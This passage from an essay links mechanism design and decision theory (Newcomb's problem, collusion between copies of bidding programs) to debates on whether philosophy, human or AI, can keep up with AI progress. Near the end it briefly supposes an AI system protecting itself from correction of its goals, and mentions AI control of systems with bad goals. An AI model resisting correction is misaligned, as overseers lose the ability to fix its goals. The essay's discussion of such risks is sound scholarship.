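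Li's definition generalises the example. A strategy is obviously dominant if, for every alternative, at the earliest point where the two differ, the worst result the strategy could lead to is at least as good as the best result the alternative could lead to. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if everyone has such a strategy. Li proves that the obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that a person can recognise as dominant if she knows what each of her choices might lead to but cannot reason case by case.

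The neighbours' pivotal rule fails this test. If the first neighbour honestly reports +40, he might not get the park, and if he reports +50, he might get the park without paying.

Other economists have since defined an even simpler class, the strongly obviously strategy-proof mechanisms. *Are simple mechanisms optimal when agents are unsophisticated?* matches each class to a skill that participants can do without:

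| Class of mechanism | Skill that participants can do without |
|---|---|
| Strategy-proof | Predicting other people's strategies |
| Obviously strategy-proof | Contingent reasoning |
| Strongly obviously strategy-proof | Foresight about their own later moves |

To test the idea, Li recruited 144 students, divided them into groups of four and compared pairs of mechanisms that should produce the same results. In one pair, each group shared out four prizes worth between nothing and $1.25, and everyone could see what each prize was worth. Some groups submitted ranked lists, and a computer gave each player in turn their highest-ranked prize still available. Other groups took turns to pick a prize. With lists, 36 per cent of games ended in an allocation that sensible play would not produce, compared with 7 per cent when players took turns. Unusual tastes can't explain the errors, since nobody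 prefers $1 to $1.25. In a one-off version with stakes twelve times as high, the figures were 40 and 8 per cent.

Li found a similar difference in auctions. Over the first five rounds, the second-highest bid differed from the second-highest value by $8.04 on average with sealed bids and by $3.19 with a clock. Over the next five, the gaps fell to $4.99 and $1.77. These are large errors, since the winner of an auction with honest bidders could expect a profit of only about $4.

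Many useful mechanisms have no obviously strategy-proof version. Li proves this for top trading cycles with three or more people, and Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski prove it for deferred acceptance under some school priorities. A city like Boston may therefore have to choose between an obviously strategy-proof rule and a stable one. *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2025) cites a proof that no obviously strategy-proof auction of several goods always gives them to the people who value them most, even if each bidder's values for the goods add up.

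Later experiments, reviewed in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang 2026), suggest that Li's definition captures only part of what makes a mechanism easy. In the most informative one, Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch had people submit sealed bids and then watch a clock work out the result. Like an ordinary sealed-bid auction, this one is not obviously strategy-proof, yet it removed about half of the gap in errors between sealed-bid and clock auctions. Letting people decide while the clock ran, which makes the auction obviously strategy-proof, removed only another 12 per cent, and that effect was not statistically significant. Letting them see when rivals quit removed almost 40 per cent, although that information should not have affected their bids.

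Zhang proposes that a clock helps because it draws attention to small comparisons. A bidder at $8 only has to ask whether she would still want the object at the next price. Sudoku is obviously strategy-proof, because there are no other players to reason about, but it is still hard, perhaps because correcting one square of a badly wrong grid gives no sign of progress. The explanation fits most of the experiments, but the paper is preliminary, and people who watched the clock may instead have learnt from seeing what happened to their own bids.

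### Newcomb's problem

Economists who run these experiments treat a departure from the dominant strategy as a mistake. Whether it is always a mistake depends on a dispute about rational choice that began in 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb.

A clear box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. A woman may take the closed box alone or both boxes. The day before, a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time put the million in the closed box only if he expected her to take that box alone.

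Causal decision theorists tell her to take both boxes, because her choice can't change what is already in the closed one. If the million is there with probability *p*, taking only the closed box gives her an average of 1,000,000*p* dollars, and taking both gives her 1,000 more. Evidential decision theorists judge an act by what she should expect on learning that she has done it. If she takes only the closed box, it almost certainly contains the million, so she should expect 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, she should expect 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000.

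Both theories multiply the utility *u*(*o*) of each outcome *o* by a probability and add up the results, but they use different probabilities:

- Evidential: Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) *u*(*o*), where *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the news that she does *a*.
- Causal: Σ *P*(*o* | do(*a*)) *u*(*o*), where do(*a*) means that she intervenes to do *a*, so that the act is no evidence about its own causes.

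Each theory has awkward consequences. Causal decision theorists predictably leave with less money. Evidential decision theorists have trouble with the smoking lesion, an imaginary case in which smoking is harmless but the same inherited condition causes both a taste for cigarettes and cancer. An evidential decision theorist who enjoys smoking would apparently have to give it up to avoid evidence that she has the condition, although giving it up would not protect her from cancer.

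Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a third theory, functional decision theory. It treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and the agent asks, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has in effect worked out the same function in advance, so the agent takes only the closed box. The lesion does not depend on the function's output, so the agent smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that their theory does better than both rivals in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver will rescue a man from the desert only if she can see that he will pay her once they reach town. She leaves behind anyone who would see no reason to pay once he was safe, but she rescues a follower of functional decision theory, who would pay.

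The main difficulty for functional decision theory is that a function's outputs are fixed, yet the theory asks what would happen if the function returned a different one. This is like asking what would follow if 7 were even, and there is no agreed method for answering such questions. It is also unclear when two people who reason in similar ways count as using the same function.

The dispute is still active, as *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) shows. It matters to mechanism designers because the causal argument for taking both boxes has the same form as the proof that honesty is a dominant strategy. In both arguments, the reason to choose an option is that it does at least as well as any other in every case, holding fixed everything the chooser does not control.

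### Two bidders who think alike

Suppose two nearly identical bidders each value an object at 10 in a second-price auction, and a coin decides ties. If both bid 10, the winner pays 10 and neither gains anything. If both bid 0, the winner pays nothing, so each expects to gain 5. The first bidder's expected gains are:

| First bidder's bid | If the second bids 10 | If the second bids 0 |
|---|---|---|
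| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 |

Within each column, bidding 10 is at least as good as bidding 0. The proof that honesty is dominant makes this comparison for every bid the other person might make. But suppose the first bidder is sure that the second will bid the same amount as she does. Then she expects 0 if both bid 10 and 5 if both bid 0, and the other two entries in the table are irrelevant to her.

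She need not be certain that the bids will match. Suppose both bidders consider only these two bids, and she thinks the other will match hers with probability *q*, whichever she chooses. On the evidential theory, bidding 0 is worth 5*q* and bidding 10 is worth 10(1 − *q*), so she should bid 0 if *q* is greater than 2/3. On the causal theory, the chance that the other bids 0 is some number *r* that doesn't depend on her own bid. Bidding 10 is then worth 10*r* and bidding 0 only 5*r*, so she has no reason to bid dishonestly, however alike the two bidders are. On the functional theory, she should bid 0 if both bids come from the same decision procedure, but not if they tend to match only because the bidders have similar temperaments.

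The seller loses 10 if both bid 0. A minimum price of 8 would limit the loss to 2, because linked bidders would both bid 8 and each expect to gain 1.

This differs from the neighbours' joint lie about the park, which neither had a reason to abandon alone, because either bidder could raise her expected gain from 5 to 10 by bidding 10 while the other stayed at 0. The auction is closer to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) credits Steven Brams and David Lewis with pointing out in the 1970s that playing this game against someone similar closely resembles Newcomb's problem.

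Changing the rule for ties helps only partly. In Li's auctions a tie meant no sale, so two bidders who both bid 0 would have earned nothing. But linked bidders could each choose at random between 0 and 1. A given bidder would then bid 1 against 0 a quarter of the time, winning the object and paying nothing, for an expected gain of 2.5. If both bid honestly, they would tie and earn nothing.

The same trick works in a clock auction with that rule, even though the auction is obviously strategy-proof. According to Li's later survey, *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), the members of a group cannot all strictly gain by deviating together from honest play in such a mechanism. That result does not rule out the trick, because only one bidder gains on each occasion, though both gain on average.

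### When are the links real?

Among strangers, the links are probably too weak to matter. A bidder would have to be more than two-thirds sure that the other would match her bid of 0, and nothing in the experiments suggests that people bid low together. Zhang cites a 1987 experiment by John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin in which people in sealed-bid second-price auctions tended to bid too much. Even if a bidder knows that she and her rival have similar temperaments, the link may fade on reflection, because once she notices which way she is leaning, she has already learnt most of what her bid could tell her about the other person.

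Copies of software are a more realistic case. Two copies of a program that makes no random choices will submit the same bid if they receive the same information, so *q* is 1. Different valuations or random choices make matching bids less likely. The seller also has to know how the program reasons, since two copies that follow causal decision theory will both bid 10. Researchers run auctions with language models as bidders, and *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports that they respond to different auction formats much as people do. That is useful evidence about simplicity, but it does not establish how copies would treat one another.

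If the programs can read each other's code, low bids don't require an unusual theory of decision. Suppose each bidder submits a program that bids 0 if the other program is identical to it and 10 otherwise. Both then bid 0 and expect to gain 5. A bidder who switched to a different program would face a rival bid of 10 and gain nothing. Neither can do better by switching, even on the causal theory, because a bidder's choice of program affects what the other program bids. Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium in 2004 and proved that a wide range of outcomes can arise this way.

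Tennenholtz's programs are fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs with the same purpose will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. The paper instead uses programs that cooperate when they can prove that their opponent will. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes another solution to the prisoner's dilemma, a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. When two such programs play each other, each simulation starts another until one program cooperates without simulating. The others copy it, so both players cooperate.

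Cooperation between bidders is collusion from the seller's point of view. A seller who made all the bidding programs public, perhaps to reassure bidders that the auction was fair, would make collusion easier. Program equilibrium does not guarantee collusion, however. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that mutual defection remains an equilibrium too.

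### What experiments can settle

Much of the gap between theory and behaviour is an empirical question. Researchers can test whether better advice would have helped the Israeli applicants, and they could show bidders a clock before their first bid to see whether the clock helps without feedback. They can also measure how often copies of a program match each other's bids, and whether the copies bid low. A seller who only wants to forecast revenue can do so from these results without deciding which theory of rational choice is correct.

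But designers also give advice. The Israeli matching system told applicants that false preferences could only hurt them. All three theories support that advice when applicants choose independently. If an auctioneer gave the same advice to two copies of a program and both followed it, each would give up an expected gain of 5. A causal decision theorist would still call it good advice, because each copy does at least as well by being honest, given what the other does. A tournament could show that copies that bid 0 earn more, but causal decision theorists already accept that and deny that it makes the low bid rational. So a developer can't use more auctions to settle how a bidding program should reason.

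## Why do some researchers doubt that philosophy will supply the answers in time?

Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem since 1969, and for most of that time nobody outside philosophy had a reason to hurry them. Developers whose programs may bid against copies of themselves now have one, as does anyone writing rules for an economy in which software makes many of the decisions. Some researchers expect that people will have to write those rules before philosophers have settled what the rules should achieve.

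Their argument has three premises:

- People cannot design good rules for a society transformed by AI without answers to hard questions about value and rational choice.
- Philosophers take a very long time to answer such questions.
- AI powerful enough to transform society will arrive sooner than the answers, and people may be unable to undo the choices they make then.

### The argument from philosophical difficulty

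The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote of "philosophy with a deadline" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He reasoned that whoever makes a discovery usually only makes it earlier than someone else would have. He concluded that philosophers should work first on what people need to know before machines surpass humans, and leave the eternal questions to more capable successors. Bostrom was giving advice about priorities and did not predict that philosophers would fail.

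Wei Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, is gloomier. He thinks a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right, and he could find only five ways in which that might happen:

1. People solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program the answers into AI.
2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that understanding into AI. Wei Dai calls this solving metaphilosophy.
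3. AI systems learn philosophical reasoning from people, or simulate people who are doing it.
4. Everyone agrees to halt technological progress after AI arrives but before people settle space, and humanity spends thousands or millions of years thinking. Researchers call this the long reflection.
5. AI systems remain corrigible, which means that they accept correction from their users. Users who care about philosophy keep a fair share of the world's resources until someone solves the problems, and ignorance causes no disaster in the meantime.

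Each of these could go wrong. Competition gives developers little time for the first. The second and third depend on how well AI systems can do philosophy. The fourth needs worldwide agreement, and the fifth depends on people's values surviving years of contact with persuasive machines.

One commenter called the list an argument from lack of imagination. Wei Dai answered that he had never claimed it was complete, and that finding only difficult solutions after years of looking is some evidence that the problem is hard. That is fair, although few people had been looking. Another commenter objected to fair shares because people might be horrified by what others do with theirs. The same problem arises with Lewd and Prude, who each care whether the other reads a particular book.

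The longest exchange was about the fifth way. Rohin Shah, who was then writing a newsletter on alignment research, agreed that the problem was real and that almost nobody was working on it, but was unsure how important it was. He argued that if the people overseeing an AI system are cautious and care about philosophy, a corrigible system will try not to corrupt their values, and they can use it to work on the remaining questions. Wei Dai replied that companies compete for customers, so their systems will have to obey users who may not be cautious or care about philosophy. If the systems obey the companies instead, the companies will gain enormous power, which could corrupt them. A system might also change its user's values just by asking for guidance.

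Shah accepted the point about power but thought that people face most of these dangers with or without AI. He thought the dangers might be a reason to believe humanity is in trouble, but not a reason to work on metaphilosophy now instead of later, with AI's help. He also suggested that over the past few centuries moral progress had improved the world faster than technology had corrupted people's values. He admitted that this was weak evidence, because people who had inherited corrupted values would not notice.

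Others deny that the problem is philosophical. In a discussion collected in *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, the commenter Noosphere89 argues that aligning AI requires no philosophical progress, because the task is to make a system reliably follow whatever goals people give it. That may be right about the engineering, but it does not help a mechanism designer, whose difficulty is choosing the goals. An engineer who could make a system pursue any objective perfectly would still have to decide whether it should maximise the sum of people's utilities or follow leximin.

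### Can people design new social roles at all?

A related dispute concerns the social sciences as well as philosophy. Tan Zhi-Xuan, who later co-wrote the critique of preferentism, argued in a 2022 talk that AI systems should follow agreed norms for their social roles. The argument rests on contractualism, the view that moral rules are those that people could justify to one another. An energy grid might have to be both efficient and fair to every citizen, while a personal assistant would have to protect its user's privacy. The systems would also help people revise these norms.

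One reader objected that "we lack the intellectual tools" to design such roles and norms, because the social sciences are not advanced enough. In the talk, Xuan had illustrated the proposal with a saying of Confucius, that a society works when lords, ministers, fathers and sons each play their part. The reader saw a warning in China's failure to design new roles and institutions in time when industrialised European powers challenged it. After decades of conflict, China adopted a Communist government that caused immense suffering. The reader accepted that social science has improved since then, but expected AI to bring faster change and agents unlike any that social scientists have studied. The reader preferred to treat AI systems as maximisers of expected utility, because that approach can at least build on well-understood mathematics.

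The history supports only part of this. Japan faced the same powers in the same period with no better social science, and it rebuilt its government, army and schools within a few decades, largely by adapting foreign models. Its later wars were a catastrophe, but it could design institutions. A society can apparently adapt without much theory if it has working examples to copy. The worry is reasonable in this form, because nobody has yet run an economy in which AI systems do most of the work, so there is no example to copy. The appeal to mathematics is weaker. Harsanyi's theorem is as rigorous as anything in the field, but the planner must still choose how much weight to give each person's utility.

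The most relevant reply comes from Xuan, who was answering someone else's objection that norms made for humans would fail among AI systems, as they would in a society of octopuses. Xuan expects that for some time AI will mostly help people with existing tasks, and that existing laws and norms, or extensions of them, will be enough for this. If that goes well, people can control the move to a mostly automated economy more carefully and adjust the rules as they go. Xuan calls this a "big 'if'" and concedes that a sudden transition would make the objection much stronger, though it would also make learning everyone's preferences even harder.

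Gradual extension resembles Sönmez's minimalist market design, and both can preserve injustices in the original rules. But gradual extension greatly reduces what a designer needs from philosophers. A town that extends its rules for human taxi drivers to driverless cars has to decide who pays for an accident, and it can do that without a theory of value.

### How slow is philosophy?

David Bourget and David Chalmers have twice surveyed professional philosophers. In 2009 they put 30 questions to about 2,000 members of 99 leading departments, mostly in the English-speaking analytic tradition, and about 47 per cent replied. Li took his figure for consequentialism from this survey. In 2020 they invited 7,685 philosophers from a much wider range of departments to answer 50 to 100 questions, and 1,785 (23 per cent) finished.

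Three of the questions bear directly on design. One is Newcomb's problem, and another is whether moral realism is true, which is roughly the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The third asks whether the right general theory of ethics is deontology (which starts from duties), consequentialism (from results) or virtue ethics (from good character). The table includes only people who chose one of the listed answers.

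| Question | Answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | 60% | 56% |
| | Take the closed box alone | 40% | 44% |
| Metaethics | Moral realism | 67% | 70% |
| | Moral anti-realism | 33% | 30% |
| Normative ethics | Deontology | 38% | 30% |
| | Consequentialism | 35% | 32% |
| | Virtue ethics | 26% | 38% |

The two columns describe different populations, so the apparent rise of virtue ethics from last place to first may only reflect who received the second survey. The response rates were 47 and 23 per cent, so those who replied may also be untypical. Even taken at face value, the figures show no rapid move towards agreement. Support for moral realism grew by about four percentage points in eleven years, and at that rate it would take roughly another seventy years to reach 95 per cent. Opinion on Newcomb's problem moved slightly closer to an even split.

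A post on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, presents the pessimist's inference that if philosophers can't agree on their answers, they make no progress. The post exaggerates how divided philosophers are over whether morality is objective, describing opinion as almost evenly split when realists outnumber anti-realists by more than two to one. Few philosophers accept the inference. In 2020, only 4 per cent thought that philosophy had made no progress, while 47 per cent thought it had made a little and 42 per cent a lot.

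In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers (2014) takes it as obvious that there has been some progress. He measures progress by how far a field's members have converged on the truth about its big questions, with mathematics and the natural sciences as the standard. He counts the questions that were big at the start of a period, since today's are big partly because people still disagree about them. Of the 23 open problems in mathematics that David Hilbert listed in 1900, mathematicians have clearly solved about ten and partly solved another seven. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), and have come close on a few at most.

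The comparison is a little unfair, since Hilbert was setting a research programme for experts and Russell was introducing beginners to centuries-old puzzles. But the 2009 survey results support the same conclusion. Only one view, that there is an external world and we can know about it, had more than 80 per cent support, and on 23 of the 30 questions the most popular view had less than 60 per cent.

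One objection to this doubt is that philosophy's successes are credited to the subjects that split off from it. Physics was once part of philosophy, and psychology, logic, linguistics and economics split off later. Chalmers replies that the questions these subjects have resolved were only a small fraction of philosophy's big questions in 1809 or 1909. That is a good reply about philosophy's reputation, but a designer can use the results of every subject that has split off, whether or not they count as philosophy.

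*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) lists Daniel Stoljar among the more optimistic writers on the subject. In a 2017 book, Stoljar argued that people mistake a lasting topic for a single unanswered question. Philosophers may answer one question about the mind and then take up another that sounds much the same, so outsiders think they have made no progress. Voting theory fits this description well, since Condorcet, Arrow and Sen each answered a different question. It is settled that majorities can form cycles, though people still disagree about what makes an outcome good for a society.

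This example also shows where philosophers and researchers in neighbouring fields agree. Chalmers finds a good deal of convergence on smaller claims, especially negative ones that rule out a specific view and conditional ones that connect one view with another. Arrow's theorem is both, because it rules out a kind of voting rule if one accepts his five requirements. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem and Harsanyi's argument for the weighted sum are also conditional, and people who reject their premises still accept the proofs.

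Causal modelling is a slightly different kind of success because it did not require agreement on what causation is. Philosophers had disagreed about that at least since David Hume in the eighteenth century, and in 2020 they were still divided about laws of nature. But in the 1980s and 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl, along with philosophers including Clark Glymour and Peter Spirtes, worked out how to calculate the effect of an intervention from a diagram of causes and some data. Epidemiologists now use these methods, and Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent depends on them.

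Precision does not always end a dispute, however. Causal and evidential decision theorists both have exact formulas and can calculate what each one recommends, but they still disagree about which one a rational person should use. The premise that philosophy is slow is therefore true of choosing between whole theories of ethics or rationality, but much less true of working out what follows from each theory and which goals are compatible. Designers need both kinds of answer, but the second kind is enough for much of their work.

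### How much time is there?

Some forecasters expect AI to match human experts at almost all mental work within a few years, while others do not expect it until around the middle of the century. *Wei Dai's Shortform* suggests that solving metaphilosophy may take "at least multiple decades", judging by comparable subjects such as metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics. In a 2019 discussion of the long reflection, Dai thought it fairly likely that people would need at least a hundred years. Even the later forecasts would leave too little time for that.

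For narrower questions, it matters a great deal whether researchers have a few years or a few decades. In the 23 years between Hurwicz's first paper and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, economists discovered the pivotal rule, the revelation principle and the limits of strategy-proof voting. Researchers might reasonably hope to make as much progress in 25 years on auctions in which the bidders are copies of a program, but in three years they probably wouldn't even agree on the definitions.

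People might also be able to postpone the deadline. Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, wants to leave as many philosophically confusing questions as possible to the long reflection. Until then, he would preserve humanity's options through AI control, which means keeping AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are bad. Wei Dai objects that better control makes AI more useful commercially, which speeds up the race between developers and makes a pause harder to arrange. Postponement is also difficult for institutions, because a society that has not decided what is fair still has to divide things up, and the people who do well under its temporary rules will have a motive and the means to keep them.

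Time pressure can also come from sources other than AI. In his 2019 exchange with Wei Dai, Shah said the problem arises because people's moral judgement is unreliable in unfamiliar circumstances, which any rapid change can produce. Wei Dai thought moral progress would have a better chance of keeping pace with technology without AI, but he would still have been quite concerned.

### Agreement, or an answer that is good enough?

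The argument is much stronger if design requires answers that philosophers agree on than if it requires only answers good enough to act on. In the discussion of Wei Dai's essay, a commenter called William_S distinguished a pretty good future from the best possible one. People might learn enough philosophy for the first quite easily, even if the second were beyond them. Wei Dai accepted that there was a significant chance of this, but said that people trying to minimise the risk of catastrophe shouldn't rely on it. William_S would have counted a future of happy lives as pretty good, while Wei Dai was also concerned that such a future might miss far larger amounts of value. William_S ended by accepting the argument as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, but not as proof that humanity is doomed without enormous progress.

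The premises support little more than that conclusion, which itself assumes that more effort would help. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* points out that professional philosophers now produce far more work than they used to and still have not converged on the big questions. If further work has the same result, a designer should not expect much from it. Philosophy has a better record on smaller questions, such as whether two kinds of fairness are compatible or what a given theory recommends when bidders are copies, and few philosophers have worked on such questions with a designer in mind.

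The commenter who complained about lack of imagination suspected that alignment researchers could make adequate progress without settled foundations, as physicists have with quantum electrodynamics. This theory of light and electrons makes extremely precise predictions although, in his account, its mathematics is still inconsistent. Li's remark about bridges is similar. These examples give some hope, but physicists know that their theory is adequate because they can compare it with experiments, and engineers can see whether a bridge stands. A city can check whether its admissions rule leaves places empty, but it has no comparable test for whether leximin is the right standard of justice.

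Without such a test, agreement among philosophers would be useful evidence, though perhaps weaker than it seems. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right and judge independently, a majority of them will be right about 98 per cent of the time, a result that also goes back to Condorcet. But philosophers teach one another and read the same books, so their judgements are far from independent. Their agreement also wouldn't make a rule acceptable to the public who had to live under it. Boston's parents, for example, would still want a say in how the city assigns school places even if every philosopher were a utilitarian.

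A designer also doesn't need agreement when the rival theories recommend the same thing. Someone who maximises total well-being and someone who gives priority to the worst off will both reject Osborne and Rubinstein's project, which benefits two wealthy people but harms ninety-nine poor ones. They will disagree about other projects, where an answer that satisfies one may be seriously wrong according to the other.

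How much this matters depends on whether people can correct the mistake. Boston replaced its admissions rule once and could do so again, so its officials did not have to settle the moral questions before choosing one. But an AI system maximising Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power with the wrong list of goals would probably protect itself, as they acknowledge, and people might then never get the chance to correct the list. Another commenter on Wei Dai's essay proposed that humanity should avoid acting on philosophical answers in ways it can't reverse. He accepted that the lost opportunities would be astronomical.

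## Could AI systems do the missing philosophy?

Shah wanted to leave metaphilosophy until AI could help with it. If that help were good enough, philosophers' slowness would matter much less.

Mathematics gives the best grounds for hope. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model and described them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

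A reader of a Lean proof does not have to trust its author, because a computer checks that the conclusion follows from the axioms and definitions. The reader only has to make sure that the formal statement means what it should. Nobody can check in this way whether leximin is the right standard of justice. A model could write 722 essays on the subject, but philosophers would have to read them and would probably disagree about which were good.

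### Why philosophy might fall behind

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one, as in sudoku, but many philosophical arguments are more like chess moves. To check whether a move is the best one available, a player has to consider the replies to it, the replies to those replies and all the alternatives, which is as much work as finding the best move. Similarly, a philosophical argument succeeds if every objection to it has a good answer, and each answer has to survive objections of its own. If there are ten serious responses at every step, there are 10,000 lines of argument after four steps.

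One reply is that a conclusion would be of little use if checking it meant following 10,000 lines of argument. People can build on Arrow's theorem because its proof is short. That is a good reason to ask AI systems for short arguments, but the right answers may not have any.

The difficulty of checking also affects how much AI companies can gain by spending more. In a November 2026 essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to handle rapid progress in AI, James Tillman distinguished two kinds of model. Some stop improving once they use more computing power on a task than they did in training. Others keep improving, so a model that learned with at most 100,000 word-fragments of reasoning per task might do better still with a million. Tillman expects this improvement to go furthest where small steps of progress are easy to recognise, as in mathematics and hacking. A company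 could then buy much better mathematics, but perhaps only slightly better ethics. He also expects the benefit to spread as AI systems learn to detect finer differences in quality, so the gap may not last.

Commercial incentives also favour other work over philosophy, because customers will pay for software that works but few are asking for a better theory of justice. That could change if bad philosophy cost companies money, for instance if their bidding programs kept competing against copies of themselves and eroding the companies' profits.

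Wei Dai discussed this danger with Fin Moorhouse on Forethought's podcast. They discussed whether "wisdom", Forethought's term for philosophical and strategic competence, will inevitably lag dangerously behind AI's abilities in coding, mathematics and science. They also discussed whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI's answers about the long-run future.

### Is philosophy a special case?

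An AI system with bad assumptions about ethics, decision theory or infinity might still have enough practical intelligence to cause a catastrophe. *What is "metaphilosophy" and how does it relate to AI safety?* gives this as the reason for Wei Dai's interest in metaphilosophy.

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he described how he arrived at the subject. As a teenager he moved from science to the philosophy of science, and at about 20 he found what seemed an elegant solution to it in probability theory. Asking where probability theory came from led him to decision theory, and asking where decision theory came from led him to philosophers and what they do.

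Part of the elegant solution was the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It represents each hypothesis as a computer program that generates predictions, and gives a program of *ℓ* bits a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), so shorter programs start with more weight. A scientist discards the programs that the data contradict and divides the probability among the rest in proportion to their weights. If only two programs survive, one of 10 bits and one of 13, the shorter is eight times as likely and gets 8/9 of the probability. Nobody can do this calculation for all possible programs, but it is an exact account of ideal learning from data. Wei Dai complains that philosophy has no such account, even an impractical one.

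The same formula will not work for questions about value. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for short programs is not enough to identify what a person wants, even with complete data about the person's behaviour.

The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson regards philosophy as a science, though not a natural one, in which thousands of researchers make small contributions. He thinks it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another, and that theoretical physics may be closer to analytic philosophy than to experimental physics. If he is right, there is less reason to expect the methods that automate physics to fail in philosophy.

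But calling philosophy a science doesn't show that developers can train an AI system to do it. They can train a system in mathematics by rewarding correct answers, because they can check them. A system that calculated that 2 + 2 = 5 would soon fail at other tasks, but one with a false theory of justice might never fail at anything its developers measured. Within philosophy, developers can check Harsanyi's derivation of the weighted sum as easily as any other proof, but they couldn't grade a system's choice between the sum and leximin without first making that choice themselves.

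One commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* thought that philosophers should get more feedback from the world, for example by building companies and institutions. Wei Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had ever cleared up that way. The commenter answered that acting in the world had done far more than reading and thinking to clear up confusions about practical decisions and personal values. That is believable, and acting in the world may make a person wiser. It is less clear what an AI system could learn about justice this way, since a company can prosper under an unjust rule.

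The commenter also suspected there might be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. Wei Dai accepted this was possible and wished more people would study it. Few people were working on these questions. Wei Dai described the positions of four people he knew, one of whom had an idea for making AI philosophically competent but had been too busy to publish it.

### Two plans for training an AI philosopher

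Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at Forethought who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, is much more hopeful. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, he gives about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. He thinks that even if AI did not find those answers, it would probably get closer to them than people do.

Adelstein argues that evolution never selected for the right answer to Newcomb's problem, yet it produced creatures who know some philosophy. Developers could aim at philosophical ability directly, so they should do better. The argument is most convincing for things that nearly everyone claims to know, such as Adelstein's example that the external world is real. It is weaker for the disputed questions that designers need to answer, because it is unclear whether people know the answers.

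Adelstein calls his own proposal the escalating ladder:

1. Human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, whether or not they agree with the conclusions.
2. Developers use the grades to make systems that are somewhat better at philosophy than the graders.
3. Those systems grade the next generation, which grades the one after that, and so on.

The plan depends on being able to recognise better philosophy than one can write. Most people who read philosophy can do this to some extent, since they can tell that Derek Parfit was very good at it without being able to match him. Adelstein admits that this ability might fail beyond some level, and that the best possible Kantian and the best possible utilitarian might reason equally well, in which case the plan could lead to either view.

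In a second podcast episode, Adelstein and Moorhouse discussed whether anyone could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy. Forethought reports that Moorhouse doubted whether having AI systems evaluate one another works well enough. They also discussed how people might select against conclusions they find weird, and so lock in something mediocre.

Even a slight prejudice of this kind could do a lot of damage over many generations. Suppose that half of the first AI systems lean towards a moral view that is correct but sounds bizarre, and that graders pass every system with ordinary views but only 90 per cent of the others. If each generation inherits the views of the systems that passed, only about a quarter will still lean towards the correct view after ten rounds. Telling the graders to ignore conclusions would help, but Adelstein wants them to treat a sufficiently wrong conclusion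 as evidence of bad reasoning, and a correct conclusion can seem that wrong to them. In 1700, many educated Europeans might have marked a system down for concluding that every country should abolish slavery.

Graders may also favour views that raise their status. Wei Dai suspects that morality is in large part a status game, and that people rarely discuss this because talking about status tends to lower the speaker's own. A system that learned from graders' scores could learn which views people like to be seen holding.

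Adelstein thinks the most promising plan comes from Carl Shulman, another researcher on the future of AI. Developers would train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to forming beliefs. For example, one might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another might prefer simple general principles. The developers would test all the systems on questions with checkable answers, in fields like mathematics, physics and forecasting. They would then ask the system that did best the questions whose answers can't be checked.

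This would be a sensible way to weed out bad reasoners, but it can't help us choose between two systems that do equally well on the tests but disagree about ethics. Suppose both systems forecast elections perfectly, but one treats the common feeling that it is wrong to kill one person to save five as evidence about morality, and the other treats it as a bias. We couldn't tell which is right from their forecasts. Adelstein concedes that good reasoning about morality may depend on starting with the right intuitions, though he hopes that superintelligent systems would at least be free of ordinary human biases.

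Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues had already run something like a small version of this test in 2024. In *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*, they gave language models some questions with undisputed answers and others on which decision theorists disagree. The models that did better on the first set tended to favour evidential decision theory on the second. Those models are now well out of date, but the finding shows how hard it would be to interpret the results of Shulman's plan. The stronger models' preference might be evidence for evidential decision theory, or it might equally reflect something in the text or human feedback that developers used to train them.

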